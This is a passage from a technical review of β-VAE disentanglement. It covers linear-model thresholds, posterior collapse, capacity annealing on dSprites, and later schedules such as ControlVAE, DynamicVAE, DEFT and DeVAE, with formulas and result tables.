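| Plain autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.09 |

Using a full covariance lowered the β-VAE's score to about that of an autoencoder with no KL term. The low absolute scores on dSprites show how much the linear account leaves out, but the gap between the first two rows is strong evidence that the diagonal posterior causes the alignment.

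But PCA directions do not always match the generative factors. Suppose two independent factors each have λ = 50 and their patterns overlap in pixel space with a correlation of 0.6. The directions of greatest variance are then the sum of the two patterns, with variance 80, and their difference, with variance 20. A linear β-VAE learns one dimension for "both factors up" and another for "one up, the other down". If βσ² is 30, it encodes only the sum, and each factor can be only partly recovered from this shared dimension.

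### The rotation objection

*Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem that appears to contradict the analysis above. If the prior is the usual Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, rotating the latent space leaves the β-VAE objective unchanged. So for any value of β, the objective alone does not favour the true factors over a rotated mixture of them.

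The theorem holds only if the posterior covariance rotates together with the means. In the example with λ = 400 and λ = 50, the posterior variances are 0.01 and 0.08 with no correlation. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 0.045 and the covariance has magnitude 0.035. A standard encoder has no output for that covariance, so it cannot produce the rotated code that the theorem describes. Its noise must stay uncorrelated, which is why mixing the factors worsens the objective.

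The mathematical results in the two papers are therefore consistent. Rolínek and colleagues prove the same invariance for the objective with unrestricted covariances, and the alignment weakens in their full-covariance experiment. Mathieu and colleagues accept that β can influence disentanglement indirectly when the posterior is diagonal.

The objection still corrects a common description of β-VAEs, in which raising β creates the alignment. In the linear model, the unmixed code is already the best one at β = 1. Mathieu and colleagues trained β-VAEs on dSprites and found that raising β did not improve Kim and Mnih's score. Other teams found gains using different scores. Rolínek and colleagues, for example, measured 0.33 on dSprites for a β-VAE with β = 4, against 0.21 for an ordinary VAE. Mathieu and colleagues obtained better scores at a given reconstruction error by changing the prior, for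 instance by giving its dimensions unequal variances, which makes rotation matter even when the posterior does not.

### Two factors with equal variance

The argument from noise widths doesn't apply when two factors have the same optimal width. With λ = 400 for both, each posterior variance is 0.01, and rotating the pair leaves both variances unchanged and adds no correlation. A mixed code therefore adds β × ln 1 = 0 to the loss. Every rotation is equally good, so the one training reaches depends on the random starting weights.

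Rolínek and colleagues observed this in a linear β-VAE trained on two uniformly distributed factors. They stretched one of the factors by different amounts and trained from several random starts:

| Scale of one factor relative to the other | Ratio of the two λ | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

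With equal scales, four restarts gave four different orientations. The middle row is harder to explain, because any difference in scale should be enough to single out the right axes. But when the λ values are in the ratio 1.44, a 45-degree mix adds a penalty of only 0.017β over the unmixed code, compared with 0.08β at a ratio of 2.25, so training probably corrects a bad orientation slowly or stops before it has finished.

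Later work from the same group tested this dependence on variance by slightly altering each image in standard data sets. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *representation learning* page, the alterations changed the variance a little but perfectly preserved the generative factors. The leading VAE-based methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a non-variational method did as well as before. So some of the VAE-based methods' success on the original data sets came from a convenient pattern of variances in the images.

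### Posterior collapse

Posterior collapse is when the posterior equals the prior. The term applies whether a few dimensions are inactive or all of them are. In most explanations before 2019, the KL term caused collapse by pulling the posterior towards the prior.

Lucas and colleagues showed that the KL term is not the only reason latent dimensions go unused. They compared the linear VAE with probabilistic PCA, which has the same linear decoder but computes the exact probability of the data and so needs no KL penalty. When the pixel noise is fixed too high, probabilistic PCA also has stable solutions in which some latent dimensions do nothing, because the missing variation is counted as noise. They also proved that the linear VAE objective has no local maxima beyond those of probabilistic PCA.

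When the linear model learns σ² along with its other weights, the best σ² is the average variance of the directions the code leaves out. That average cannot exceed the variance of any direction the code keeps, so the threshold falls low enough for every available dimension to be useful. The collapsed solutions are then no longer stable, because training can escape them by reducing σ².

The team also trained deep, nonlinear VAEs with fixed values of σ², using 200 latent dimensions for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 500 for CelebA. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. Since σ² and β play the same role in the loss, the table also indicates how changing β would affect the results.

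| σ² | MNIST: collapsed | MNIST: KL (nats) | CelebA: collapsed | CelebA: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 29 | 81% | 56 |
| 3 | 77% | 59 | 21% | 120 |
| 1 | 27% | 125 | 3% | 213 |
| 0.3 | 2% | 179 | 75% | 267 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 369 | 33% | 484 |
| 0.03 | 0% | 305 | 0% | 1,521 |

On MNIST, the share of collapsed dimensions falls almost as the linear model predicts. On CelebA, it drops to 3%, jumps to 75% and then falls again, although the total information rises at every step. So for these face models, the linear model predicts the total information better than the number of dimensions that carry it.

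Annealing the KL weight reduced collapse only temporarily. Lucas and colleagues raised β from 0 to 1 over the first 100 epochs, or passes through the data, while holding σ² fixed. At epoch 80 fewer dimensions had collapsed than in ordinary training, but by the end the collapsed solution had returned. This follows from the formula, because the final value of βσ² sets the threshold regardless of how β changed during training. When the model learned σ² during annealing, it reached a lower noise level and kept more dimensions active.

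### Thresholds that more data cannot move

Ichikawa and Hukushima studied whether a model eventually finds a weak factor, given enough images. Their data have one factor of strength ρ and background noise of strength η in every pixel direction, so the variance along the factor's direction is ρ + η. With σ² = 1, they found that collapse is certain once β reaches ρ + η, however large the data set. When β is smaller, the code carries ½ ln((ρ + η)/β) nats. Both results match the formula derived above, with λ = ρ + η.

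The linear model also shows that β can be too low. A direction that contains only noise still has a variance of η, so a spare dimension will encode noise if β is below η. With unlimited data, the best choice for recovering the factor is β = η, which is low enough to keep the factor's variance and just high enough to exclude the noise. Small data sets need a higher β. In an example with η = 1, β = 1.5 did best until there were about 2.6 images per pixel, after which β = 1 did best. The quality of images generated by nonlinear VAEs followed the same pattern in tests on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

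*Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) proves that, for very large images, the weights of a linear VAE follow a predictable path during training. Above the threshold in β, every path ends in collapse, so more training does not help. Below it, a model with two dimensions starts with an entangled code, in which the dimensions are correlated, and the correlation fades later. Traversals of a half-trained model may therefore be a poor guide to its final code. In this analysis, KL-weight annealing speeds up learning if β rises at a suitable rate, but slows it down if β rises faster than a certain rate.

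*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the most recent extension, drops the assumption of a linear model. According to the paper, a fully collapsed VAE is stable once βσ² exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the first PCA direction. Stable here means that no small change to the encoder or decoder improves the objective. The derivation allows the encoder and decoder to be any functions, but it treats the data as Gaussian.

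Li and colleagues tested the prediction on three data sets. The networks collapsed at the predicted values: 1 for artificial Gaussian data, about 23.8 for CIFAR-10 photographs reduced to 8 by 8 grey pixels, and about 22.2 for Fashion-MNIST with a convolutional network. For the artificial data below the threshold, the linear formula predicts total information of 0.18 nats at βσ² = 0.8 and 1.09 nats at 0.5. The curve they fitted to the KL of their nonlinear networks gives 0.19 and 1.11.

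The proof covers only the point where the last active dimension collapses. Li and colleagues ran experiments in which the dimensions appeared to collapse one after another as σ² rose, as reverse water-filling predicts. They leave a theory of this sequence for nonlinear models to future work.

### Where real decoders depart from the linear model

dSprites violates the first assumption because its pixels are black or white and the decoder outputs probabilities, so there is no σ² to put into the formula. Lucas and colleagues tried to extend their analysis to such pixels and found that neither the probability of an image nor the exact posterior has a closed form. The linear model therefore suggests an order of factors for dSprites but gives no thresholds in nats.

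A second difficulty is that factors such as position do not add a fixed pattern to the picture. Once a small square has moved sideways by more than its own width, the old and new squares share no white pixels, so moving it further makes the pictures no more different. The images lie along a curve in pixel space. PCA needs many straight directions to cover the curve, while a nonlinear decoder can follow it with one dimension. The variance along any single PCA direction therefore understates what the decoder's one dimension is worth.

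A local version of the rule handles this better. Let g be the squared change in the image, summed over pixels, for a small unit step in z. Repeating the calculation for a small neighbourhood gives a posterior variance of βσ²/(g + βσ²). The precision with which the encoder encodes a factor can therefore vary between images, because g can. A dimension can then be active for some images and almost inactive for others, like the mixed dimensions that Clapham and colleagues describe.

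Discrete factors depart from the formula in the opposite direction. The code can hold any amount of information about a linear Gaussian factor, gaining half a nat each time βσ² falls by a factor of e, but it can hold at most 1.1 nats about which of three shapes is present. Once the code specifies the shape, any further capacity is used for other information, even if the shape changes many pixels.

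The linear model also fails to explain a well-known result: trained β-VAEs usually give horizontal and vertical position in dSprites separate dimensions. The two factors contribute almost exactly the same pixel variance, because both have 32 evenly spaced values and the shapes appear at every rotation, so the formula does not penalise mixing them. Something beyond variance must favour the separate axes. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) looks for an explanation in how the decoder shapes the distribution of images. It gives two conditions on the decoder's derivatives that together are necessary and sufficient for disentanglement, and connects them to the orthogonality that diagonal posteriors promote.

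## Raising the capacity during training: the order in which factors appear

In the linear model, a code limited to a few nats encodes the factors that change the most pixels, and factors that change fewer pixels are added as the limit rises. Burgess and colleagues looked for the same order in dSprites, where neither the images nor the networks are linear, and then based capacity annealing on that order.

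### A moving blob at β = 1 and β = 150

Burgess and colleagues first experimented with images that vary in only two factors, the horizontal and vertical position of a blurred blob on a black canvas. They trained one model with β = 1 and another with β = 150. The first spread the position over four latent dimensions, while the second used two.

In the β = 150 model, a small step along either dimension moves the blob a small distance. The β = 1 model behaves the same way across much of its latent space, but at some points a small step makes the blob jump. Near these points the decoded images are often poor, and some contain two blobs.

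The difference comes from how much the posteriors overlap. At β = 1 they are narrow, so a code sampled for one image rarely falls where another image's codes do, and placing two very different images side by side adds almost nothing to the loss. Such a code resembles a lookup table, as *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (Michlo, Klein and James, 2022) points out. At β = 150 the posteriors overlap widely, which pushes training to place similar images next to each other.

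Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that overlap alone would not stop these two dimensions from rotating to diagonal directions. Noise widths cannot determine the directions either when both positions change the picture equally. To test the rest of their explanation, they needed factors that change the picture by different amounts.

### True factors through a widening bottleneck

In the second experiment, Burgess and colleagues removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true position, size, shape and rotation of each dSprites drawing. Before each factor reached the decoder, the model multiplied it by a learned scale and added noise with a learned variance. If a factor's scale is zero and its noise has variance 1, the decoder receives only noise, as it does from an inactive dimension. The KL divergence from the prior therefore limits how much the decoder can learn about each factor.

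Training held the total KL close to a target, C, which rose steadily from 0.5 to 25 nats over a single run.

| Total KL (nats) | What the model uses |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | Position only; the drawings are blurs in roughly the right place |
| Below 5 | Horizontal and vertical position, in equal shares |
| About 6 | The KL of size starts to rise from zero |
| 7.3 | Reconstructions show position and size |
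| 15.4 | Reconstructions also show the shape |
| 23.8 | Reconstructions also show the rotation and look almost like the originals |

The figures of 7.3, 15.4 and 23.8 nats come from sample reconstructions at a few points during training. At each of these levels a factor is already visible, so its KL must have started to rise earlier.

At 5 nats, the horizontal and vertical positions have 2.5 nats each, enough to choose among 12 equally likely values, while the data set has 32 for each. At 3.1 nats, there is only enough to choose among about five values in each direction, so the decoder can only draw a blur that covers the likely places.

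The experiment tests which factors are worth encoding first, but not whether a model can separate them. Each factor had its own input and noise, so the model could not mix them.

### Why position comes first

Burgess and colleagues explain the order by diminishing returns. When the decoder draws a shape even a few pixels from its true place, many pixels are wrong, so information about position improves the score most. As position becomes more precise, each further nat corrects fewer pixels. Eventually a nat about size corrects more pixels than another nat about position.

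For example, suppose an image contains a white square 16 pixels wide. If the decoder draws it d pixels too far to one side, a strip on each side is wrong, for a total of 32 × d pixels. Each halving of the error takes ln 2, or 0.69, nats. Suppose also that squares are either 15 or 17 pixels wide, and that a decoder without information about the width draws them all 16 pixels wide.

| What the code gains for 0.69 nats | Pixels corrected |
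|---|---|
| Horizontal error falls from 8 pixels to 4 | 128 |
| Horizontal error falls from 4 pixels to 2 | 64 |
| Horizontal error falls from 2 pixels to 1 | 32 |
| Decoder knows whether the square is 15 or 17 pixels wide | about 32 |
| Horizontal error falls from 1 pixel to 0.5 | 16 |

The model should start encoding size at about the time the position error falls from 2 pixels to 1. Until then, the capacity is better used for position.

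Burgess and colleagues suggest two pressures that then give size a dimension of its own. First, if the model encoded size in a dimension that already encodes position, it would have to fit squares of different sizes between neighbouring positions, which would move similar pictures further apart. Using a new dimension leaves the existing arrangement unchanged. Second, size and position need different noise widths, a pressure that the linear model confirms.

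Michlo and colleagues emphasize the role of the images more. In their account, the KL term only makes posteriors overlap, and the arrangement of the code then follows the distances between images as measured by the reconstruction loss. In standard data sets such as dSprites, a small change in a factor usually changes the pixels only slightly. But when a chess piece moves from square to square, it shares no pixels with its earlier positions. All its positions are therefore equally far apart, and their order can't be inferred from pixel distances. When Michlo and colleagues built a data set with this property, VAE-based methods failed to disentangle it. Disentanglement returned once they changed the reconstruction loss so that distances followed the factors.

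This fits the explanation from diminishing returns, which also depends on pixel distances, but it means that the factors may appear in another order with a different reconstruction loss or different spacing between images. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* adopted the original explanation as recently as 2025.

### The annealed objective

To apply the idea to images with unknown factors, Burgess and colleagues put the encoder back and made the following quantity as large as possible:

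L = E[ln p(x|z)] − γ |KL − C|

The first part is the usual reconstruction term. KL is the KL term, C is the capacity in nats, and γ is a fixed weight on the distance between them. The procedure for dSprites is:

1. Build a VAE with ten latent dimensions. The encoder has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 256 units, and the decoder mirrors it.
2. Set γ to 1,000 and C to 0.
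3. At each training iteration, encode and decode a batch of images, compute L, and adjust both networks to increase it.
4. Raise C by the same small amount after every iteration, so that it reaches 25 nats after 100,000 iterations.

For CelebA, the model has 32 latent dimensions and C rises to 50 nats.

If the thresholds from the true-factor experiment carry over to this schedule, the model encodes only position for the first 20,000 iterations. It starts to encode size at about 24,000, and rotation may not be visible until about 95,000, near the end of the run.

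Because of the absolute value, the KL term is penalized for being either above or below C. When it is above C, each additional nat adds 1,000 to the loss, as in a β-VAE with β = 1,000. When it is below C, each additional nat lowers the loss by 1,000, so the encoder has to raise the KL term even if the picture gets no better. With C at 10 nats, a KL term of 9.9 or 10.1 adds 100 to the loss, about as much as 144 pixels predicted at even odds. Burgess and colleagues chose a γ this large so that the KL term would always stay close to C.

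With a fixed β, the model encodes an additional nat only if it improves reconstruction by at least β, so the images determine how many nats it uses. Capacity annealing sets the number of nats instead, and the equivalent β is the improvement in reconstruction from the last nat, which falls as the capacity rises. *ControlVAE* (Shao, Yao and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a controller that adjusts β automatically to keep the KL term on target. On dSprites, β started high and had dropped to about 1.8 by the time the KL term settled at 18 nats.

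Unlike raising the capacity, KL-weight annealing usually tightens the constraint on the code during training. Shao and colleagues describe its use in language models, where researchers raise β from 0 to 1 to keep the code from collapsing early in training.

| Procedure | What the experimenter sets | Early in training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | One weight | The same price per nat throughout | The KL term depends on β and the images |
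| KL-weight annealing, upward | A weight that rises | Information is almost free | The KL term depends on the final β and the images |
| Capacity annealing | A target that rises | The code carries almost nothing | The KL term is close to the final C |

With capacity annealing, the model first encodes the most valuable factor and then adds others, whereas with upward KL-weight annealing it may encode many factors at once and then have to drop the least valuable ones.

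### The order in trained models

When an encoder has to learn the factors itself, they still appear in mostly the same order. Sankarapandian and Kulis (2021), in *β-Annealed Variational Autoencoder for glitches*, tracked the KL of each dimension on dSprites as the capacity target C rose. The factors entered one at a time, starting with those that improved the reconstruction most. The same happened when they used no target and instead lowered β from 100 to 1 over 100,000 iterations, so the order does not depend on the absolute-value penalty.

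Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DEFT*, measured a threshold for each factor separately:

1. Choose a random drawing from the data set.
2. Make a small data set in which one factor takes all its possible values and the others stay fixed.
3. Train a β-VAE on it while lowering β from 200.
4. Record the β at which the code starts to carry information about the images.
5. Repeat this 50 times for each factor.

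On dSprites, the factors' thresholds were almost separate, and rotation had the lowest. Rotation's low threshold agrees with its late appearance in the true-factor experiment, and with the fixed-β model of Gupta and colleagues, which encoded size but not rotation. Wu and colleagues used β values of 70, 30, 12 and 4 to introduce the factors in stages. On a noisy version of the data set, three of the five factors had similar thresholds, so raising the capacity gradually does little to help a model separate them.

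The order of the last two factors is less settled. When Shao and colleagues raised the KL term from 0.5 to 18 nats, position appeared first, then size, but rotation appeared before shape. Plots of KL by dimension may not show this order reliably, because shape does not always get its own dimension. In the same study, a model trained with a fixed weight of 100 on |KL − C| encoded shape and size in one dimension. The KL of such a dimension rises when the model starts to encode size, so the plot cannot show when it starts to encode shape.

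### 13.5 nats of information, 25 nats of KL

The final capacity for dSprites is almost twice the information in the data set. Matthey and colleagues drew each combination of factors exactly once, so identifying an image means choosing among 737,280 equally likely possibilities:

ln 737,280 = ln 3 + ln 6 + ln 40 + ln 32 + ln 32 ≈ 13.5 nats

The terms stand for shape, size, rotation and the two positions. No code can carry more than 13.5 nats about these images, however large C is. (The limit is higher for the coloured version, where colour varies as well.)

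The KL term can still reach 25 nats because it also includes the mismatch between the pooled codes and the prior. In *ELBO surgery*, Hoffman and Johnson (2016) measured both parts for ordinary VAEs trained on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. A code can carry at most ln 60,000, or 11.0 nats, of information about which of these digits it represents.

| Latent dimensions | KL term (nats) | Information | Mismatch with the prior |
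|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

With ten or more dimensions, the information is close to its maximum, and the rest of the KL term is mismatch. For dSprites, a KL term of 25 nats must include at least 11.5 nats of mismatch.

Some of this extra KL improves the reconstruction. Suppose one dimension encodes the 32 horizontal positions, equally spaced, with a variance of 1. A posterior width of 1/32 gives a KL of 3.5 nats, which matches the information needed to choose one of 32 positions. But the noise still puts about 8% of samples closer to a neighbouring position than to the right one. Halving the width adds 0.69 nats and reduces these errors to about 1 in 2,000. The code gains little information because there was little left to gain, but fewer reconstructions come out in the wrong place.

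This also means that the thresholds in the true-factor experiment don't measure how much information is needed to specify the factors. An ideal code could specify every factor exactly with 13.5 nats, but rotation was still not visible in the reconstructions at 15.4 nats. By then, the model had used part of its KL to encode the earlier factors more reliably.

Narrowing the posterior further adds no information about position. A width of 1/320 raises the KL term to 5.8 nats, but identifying one of 32 positions still takes only 3.5. When the KL term is below C, however, any increase in it improves the objective, even one that adds no information. The encoder can raise it by narrowing a posterior that is already narrow enough, moving the means further from zero, or copying a factor into a spare dimension.

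Wu and colleagues found signs of such copying on dSprites. As C rose, the gap between C and the information in the code widened. After 50,000 iterations, the dimension that carried most of the information about size began to lose it. Wu and colleagues interpret this as information spreading to other dimensions, so a factor the model had already separated can become entangled again.

Disentanglement scores support the same conclusion. Sankarapandian and Kulis compared models using the mutual information gap. To compute it, take how much information the most informative dimension carries about a factor, subtract the amount carried by the second most informative, and divide by the total information needed to specify the factor. The score is the average of this value over all factors, and a perfect code scores 1.

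| Model on dSprites | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|
| β-VAE, β = 1 | 0.072 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.078 |
| β-VAE, β = 16 | 0.141 |
| Capacity annealing, final C = 5 | 0.334 |
| Capacity annealing, final C = 25 | 0.025 |
| Capacity annealing, final C = 100 | 0.014 |

Capacity annealing did best by far with a capacity C of 5 nats. At 25 nats, which Burgess and colleagues recommend for dSprites, it did worse than any fixed β. Wu and colleagues also got their highest gap on dSprites with C = 5.

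The best annealed model in the table, at 5 nats, may encode little more than position. A code with 2.5 nats about each position coordinate, one dimension per coordinate, and nothing about the other three factors would score about 0.29. On these measurements, a user has to choose between a clean code for a few factors and a less clean code for more of them.

### Results on coloured shapes and chairs

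Burgess and colleagues' own results look much better than you would expect from a score of 0.025. In their traversals on coloured dSprites, each active dimension changed a single property. They report that the reconstructions are hard to tell from the originals by eye.

Burgess and colleagues also trained the model on 3D Chairs, which contains images rendered from 1,394 chair models. The reconstructions were again good, and every step of the traversals produced a plausible chair. Individual dimensions changed the viewing angle, the size, or the style of the legs or back. Because nobody knows which factors a perfect code for chairs should have, they claim only that each traversal changes "one or few" qualities, which is weaker than their claim for the shapes.

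These results are visual, and the paper reports no disentanglement score for either data set, no reconstruction error, and no measure of how results vary between random seeds. Each set of traversals starts from one image. *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018) gives the method some support, with an early outside test on simpler pictures of two balls. Trained with a weight of 150 and a capacity that rose to 12 nats, the model separated the positions of the balls in most cases.

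Shao and colleagues also got a much higher mutual information gap than 0.025 with a penalty of this form. Their model with a weight of 100 on |KL − C| scored 0.51 on average over five seeds. That figure leaves out shape, which is hard to isolate, and the weight is a tenth of the original one. A follow-up paper with the same short title, *ControlVAE* (2020), breaks down a stricter version of the score by factor:

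| Factor | Score for the model with weight 100 |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.71 |
| Vertical position | 0.70 |
| Size | 0.54 |
| Shape | 0.13 |
| Rotation | 0.08 |

The factors that enter first are also the ones the model isolates best. Shape and rotation can be visible in a reconstruction and still lack a clean dimension. Scores vary too much between these studies to judge the method's reliability from a few models. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* tests the method, which it calls AnnealedVAE, on a much larger scale.

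### Does the trade-off with reconstruction disappear?

Burgess and colleagues write in their abstract that capacity annealing produces disentangled codes "without the previous trade-off in reconstruction accuracy". They are comparing their models with the fixed-β models of Higgins and colleagues, whose reconstructions were blurrier. But the networks also differed. For the shapes, Higgins and colleagues used fully connected layers, while Burgess and colleagues used convolutional ones, which did better in the Oxford reproduction even with a fixed β. Without a fixed-β model trained on the same network, the pictures cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the schedule.

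The improvement comes partly from the larger code, since one that ends training with 25 nats can describe a drawing in more detail than one that a high β has kept small. The schedule is meant to keep the factors separate while the code grows, so that the picture becomes sharp without losing the arrangement learned at low capacity. This softens the trade-off when it works, but the measurements at C = 25 suggest that it does not always work.

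The penalty can also harm reconstruction. *ControlVAE* compares four ways of training on CelebA, three of which appear in the table below. For each it gives the lower bound on the log-probability of an image, which is the reconstruction term minus the KL term. Adding the KL term back gives the reconstruction term alone:

| Model on CelebA | KL term (nats) | Lower bound | Reconstruction term |
|---|---|---|---|
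| Ordinary VAE | 127 | −472 | −345 |
| Fixed weight on \|KL − C\| | 155 | −494 | −339 |
| Automatically adjusted β | 155 | −469 | −314 |

The model with the fixed weight used 28 nats more than the ordinary VAE but improved the reconstruction term by only 6. With the same 155 nats, the automatically adjusted model improved it by 31. Results on CIFAR-10 photographs were similar. Shao and colleagues blame the large weight, which makes training concentrate on the KL term at the expense of reconstruction. The penalty may add to the problem, because whenever the KL term crosses C, it starts pushing the encoder hard in the opposite direction.

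The original paper leaves the question open for faces, because Burgess and colleagues list their settings for CelebA but show no traversals or reconstructions from it. Their final capacity of 50 nats is less than half the 127 nats that the ordinary VAE used in the later experiment. The image sizes and networks may differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but a face model limited to 50 nats probably still has to leave out much detail.

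## Later capacity schedules and what they changed

In later tests, the large fixed weight in Burgess and colleagues' hand-set capacity ramp harmed reconstruction, and the ramp's final C of 25 nats gave poor disentanglement scores on dSprites. Newer methods adjust β by feedback, protect dimensions that have already learned a factor, or use no capacity target.

### ControlVAE adjusts β by feedback

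*ControlVAE* keeps the ordinary β-VAE objective but recalculates β at every training iteration t:

e(t) = C − KL(t)

β(t) = K_p / (1 + exp(e(t))) − K_i × [e(0) + … + e(t)] + β_min

The error e(t) is positive when the KL term is below its target. Both terms then lower β, which reduces the penalty for encoding information, so the KL term rises. When the KL term is above the target, β goes up. This is a proportional–integral (PI) controller, a standard design in industry. Its first term responds to the current error, and its sum responds to all past errors.

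For dSprites, K_p is 0.01, K_i is 0.001 and β_min is 1. If the KL term stays 2 nats above target for 1,000 iterations, the sum raises β by 2, while the first term adds at most 0.01. The sum therefore does nearly all the controlling, and *ControlVAE* shows that it is the same as the usual update for a Lagrange multiplier. On CelebA, with a target of 155 nats, a plain Lagrange multiplier did almost as well as the controller, with a lower bound on the log-probability of an image of −469.1, compared with −468.9 for the controller.

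The target rises by 0.15 nats every 5,000 iterations, about one-eighth as fast as the original ramp. With a final C of 18 nats, the mutual information gap on dSprites, excluding shape, averaged 0.543 over five seeds, compared with 0.514 for the fixed weight of 100. That difference is about the size of the spread between seeds, so better reconstruction is the controller's clearer benefit.

### DynamicVAE starts with a high β

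Shao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *DynamicVAE*, rewrote the rule so that it changes β from its previous value:

β(t) = β(t−1) + K_p [s(−e(t)) − s(−e(t−1))] − K_i e(t)

Here s(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Apart from the limits on β, adding up these changes gives the ControlVAE formula with a different starting value. ControlVAE starts with β near 1. If the KL term is then 20 nats above target, β takes 5,000 iterations to rise by 100, and the code can fill with entangled information in the meantime. DynamicVAE starts at β = 150 on dSprites, so the code carries almost nothing at first.

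Two other changes make the control smoother. The controller uses the average KL of the last five batches, because the KL of a single batch is noisy. Each 0.15-nat rise in C is spread over 1,000 iterations, and C then stays level for 5,000. An abrupt rise can make the controller lower β so far that the KL term overshoots the target, and the code may then start to represent several factors at once.

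Shao, Yang and colleagues compared the methods on dSprites in *Rethinking Controllable Variational Autoencoders*, using the stricter version of the mutual information gap. The two controlled models had a target of 20 nats, and each figure is an average over five seeds.

| Factor | β-VAE, β = 4 | Weight of 100 on the distance from C | ControlVAE | DynamicVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
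| Vertical position | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Size | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Shape | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Rotation | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

An ordinary VAE averaged only 0.05, although DynamicVAE ended training with about the same β, roughly 1, and about the same reconstruction error. In the linear model, the final β alone determines which factors survive, but in these networks β's earlier values also matter, because an arrangement learned while the code was small can persist after the code grows.

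The schedule's benefit is largest for position and size. The low rotation scores are hard to interpret because the gap subtracts the information in the second most informative dimension. A code that represents rotation with a cosine and a sine can therefore score close to zero even if it captures rotation fully. The fixed weight's high shape score overstates how well that model separates shape from size, because the two share a dimension, which can produce a large gap for both. The score also varies between experiments, and the same weight gave 0.13 for shape in *ControlVAE*.

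Shao and colleagues also removed DynamicVAE's changes one at a time. The average fell from 0.478 to 0.464 without the high starting β, 0.457 without the moving average, and 0.456 when C rose abruptly. Standard deviations across seeds ranged from 0.017 to 0.036, so these drops are weak evidence that any single change helps.

### Information can spread as the code grows

One objection to widening the bottleneck is that information about a factor can spread across several dimensions. Wu and colleagues saw this on dSprites as C rose and call it information diffusion (unrelated to diffusion models). To detect it, they calculate the share of the information about a factor that each of its two most informative dimensions carries. In a clean code, the top dimension's share is near 1 and the runner-up's is near 0. They treat a fall in the top dimension's share as a sign of spreading, though it could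 also mean that the code has lost the information altogether.

They found such falls in CascadeVAE too, which lowers the penalty on one latent dimension at a time. Their own method, DEFT, slows down learning in the parts of the encoder that have already learned something. On dSprites it works as follows:

1. Split the encoder into four separate networks with three latent dimensions each. One decoder receives all twelve values.
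2. Train for seven epochs at β = 70, so that only factors with high thresholds enter the code. The first network learns at full speed and the others at a tenth of that rate.
3. Lower β to 30 and give the full learning rate to the second network.
4. Repeat with β = 12 for the third network and β = 4 for the fourth.

The reduced rate is a compromise, because in a two-stage test a rate of zero kept the code from gaining information and higher rates increased the runner-up's share.

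Wu and colleagues trained each method 50 times per data set and counted a run as failed if its mutual information gap was below 0.1. Two of the data sets, Color and Scream, are versions of dSprites with random noise added. Another, SmallNORB, contains images of toy-like 3D objects.

| Failed runs | DEFT | β-VAE | Capacity annealing | CascadeVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 8% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
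| Color | 0% | 24% | 0% | 8% |
| SmallNORB | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Scream | 12% | 12% | 80% | 25% |

DEFT's advantage over capacity annealing comes entirely from Scream, where it failed no less often than a fixed β. On dSprites, DEFT did slightly worse than annealing, but the annealed models stopped at a capacity of C = 5, and a code that represents little more than position can pass this test. Rotation remained the hardest factor for every method to separate.

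The team also tested correlated factors with images of a triangle that always points to the centre of the canvas. All three methods separated the horizontal and vertical positions, but only DEFT gave the triangle's angle its own dimension. Position already determines the angle, so a model can omit that dimension without losing information about the picture. Whether a separate dimension is better depends on whether a user wants to vary the angle independently.

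*Disentangling Action Sequences* (Wu and Wang, 2020) presents an earlier version of the method, which used three stages on dSprites. Position separated first, followed by size and rotation. Shape was still hard to separate at the end.

### A narrower second code

In *Variational Autoencoders with Decremental Information Bottleneck for Disentanglement*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduce DeVAE, which gives each image two codes at once instead of widening the code during training. The main code has β = 1, which leaves room for detail. The second has β = 40 and is made by multiplying the mean and noise width of each dimension in the main code by learned positive numbers. The decoder must rebuild the image from either code.

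The multiplication treats each dimension separately, so it cannot mix them. The strong penalty on the second code, which makes it a narrower bottleneck than the main code, therefore also influences what each dimension of the main code represents. This penalty acts throughout training, whereas in an annealed model the pressure weakens as C rises.

The table gives averages over ten seeds. Shapes3D is a set of rendered scenes with six factors.

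| Model | dSprites: mutual information gap | dSprites: reconstruction error | Shapes3D: mutual information gap | Shapes3D: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, β = 6 | 0.17 | 48.8 | 0.42 | 35.0 |
| DynamicVAE | 0.35 | 19.3 | 0.54 | 31.0 |
| DeVAE | 0.34 | 48.3 | 0.53 | 46.8 |

DynamicVAE's most informative dimensions lost information at around 300,000 iterations, while DeVAE's information rose fairly steadily. This supports the objection to widening the bottleneck, but DynamicVAE still matched DeVAE's disentanglement and reconstructed the images much better.

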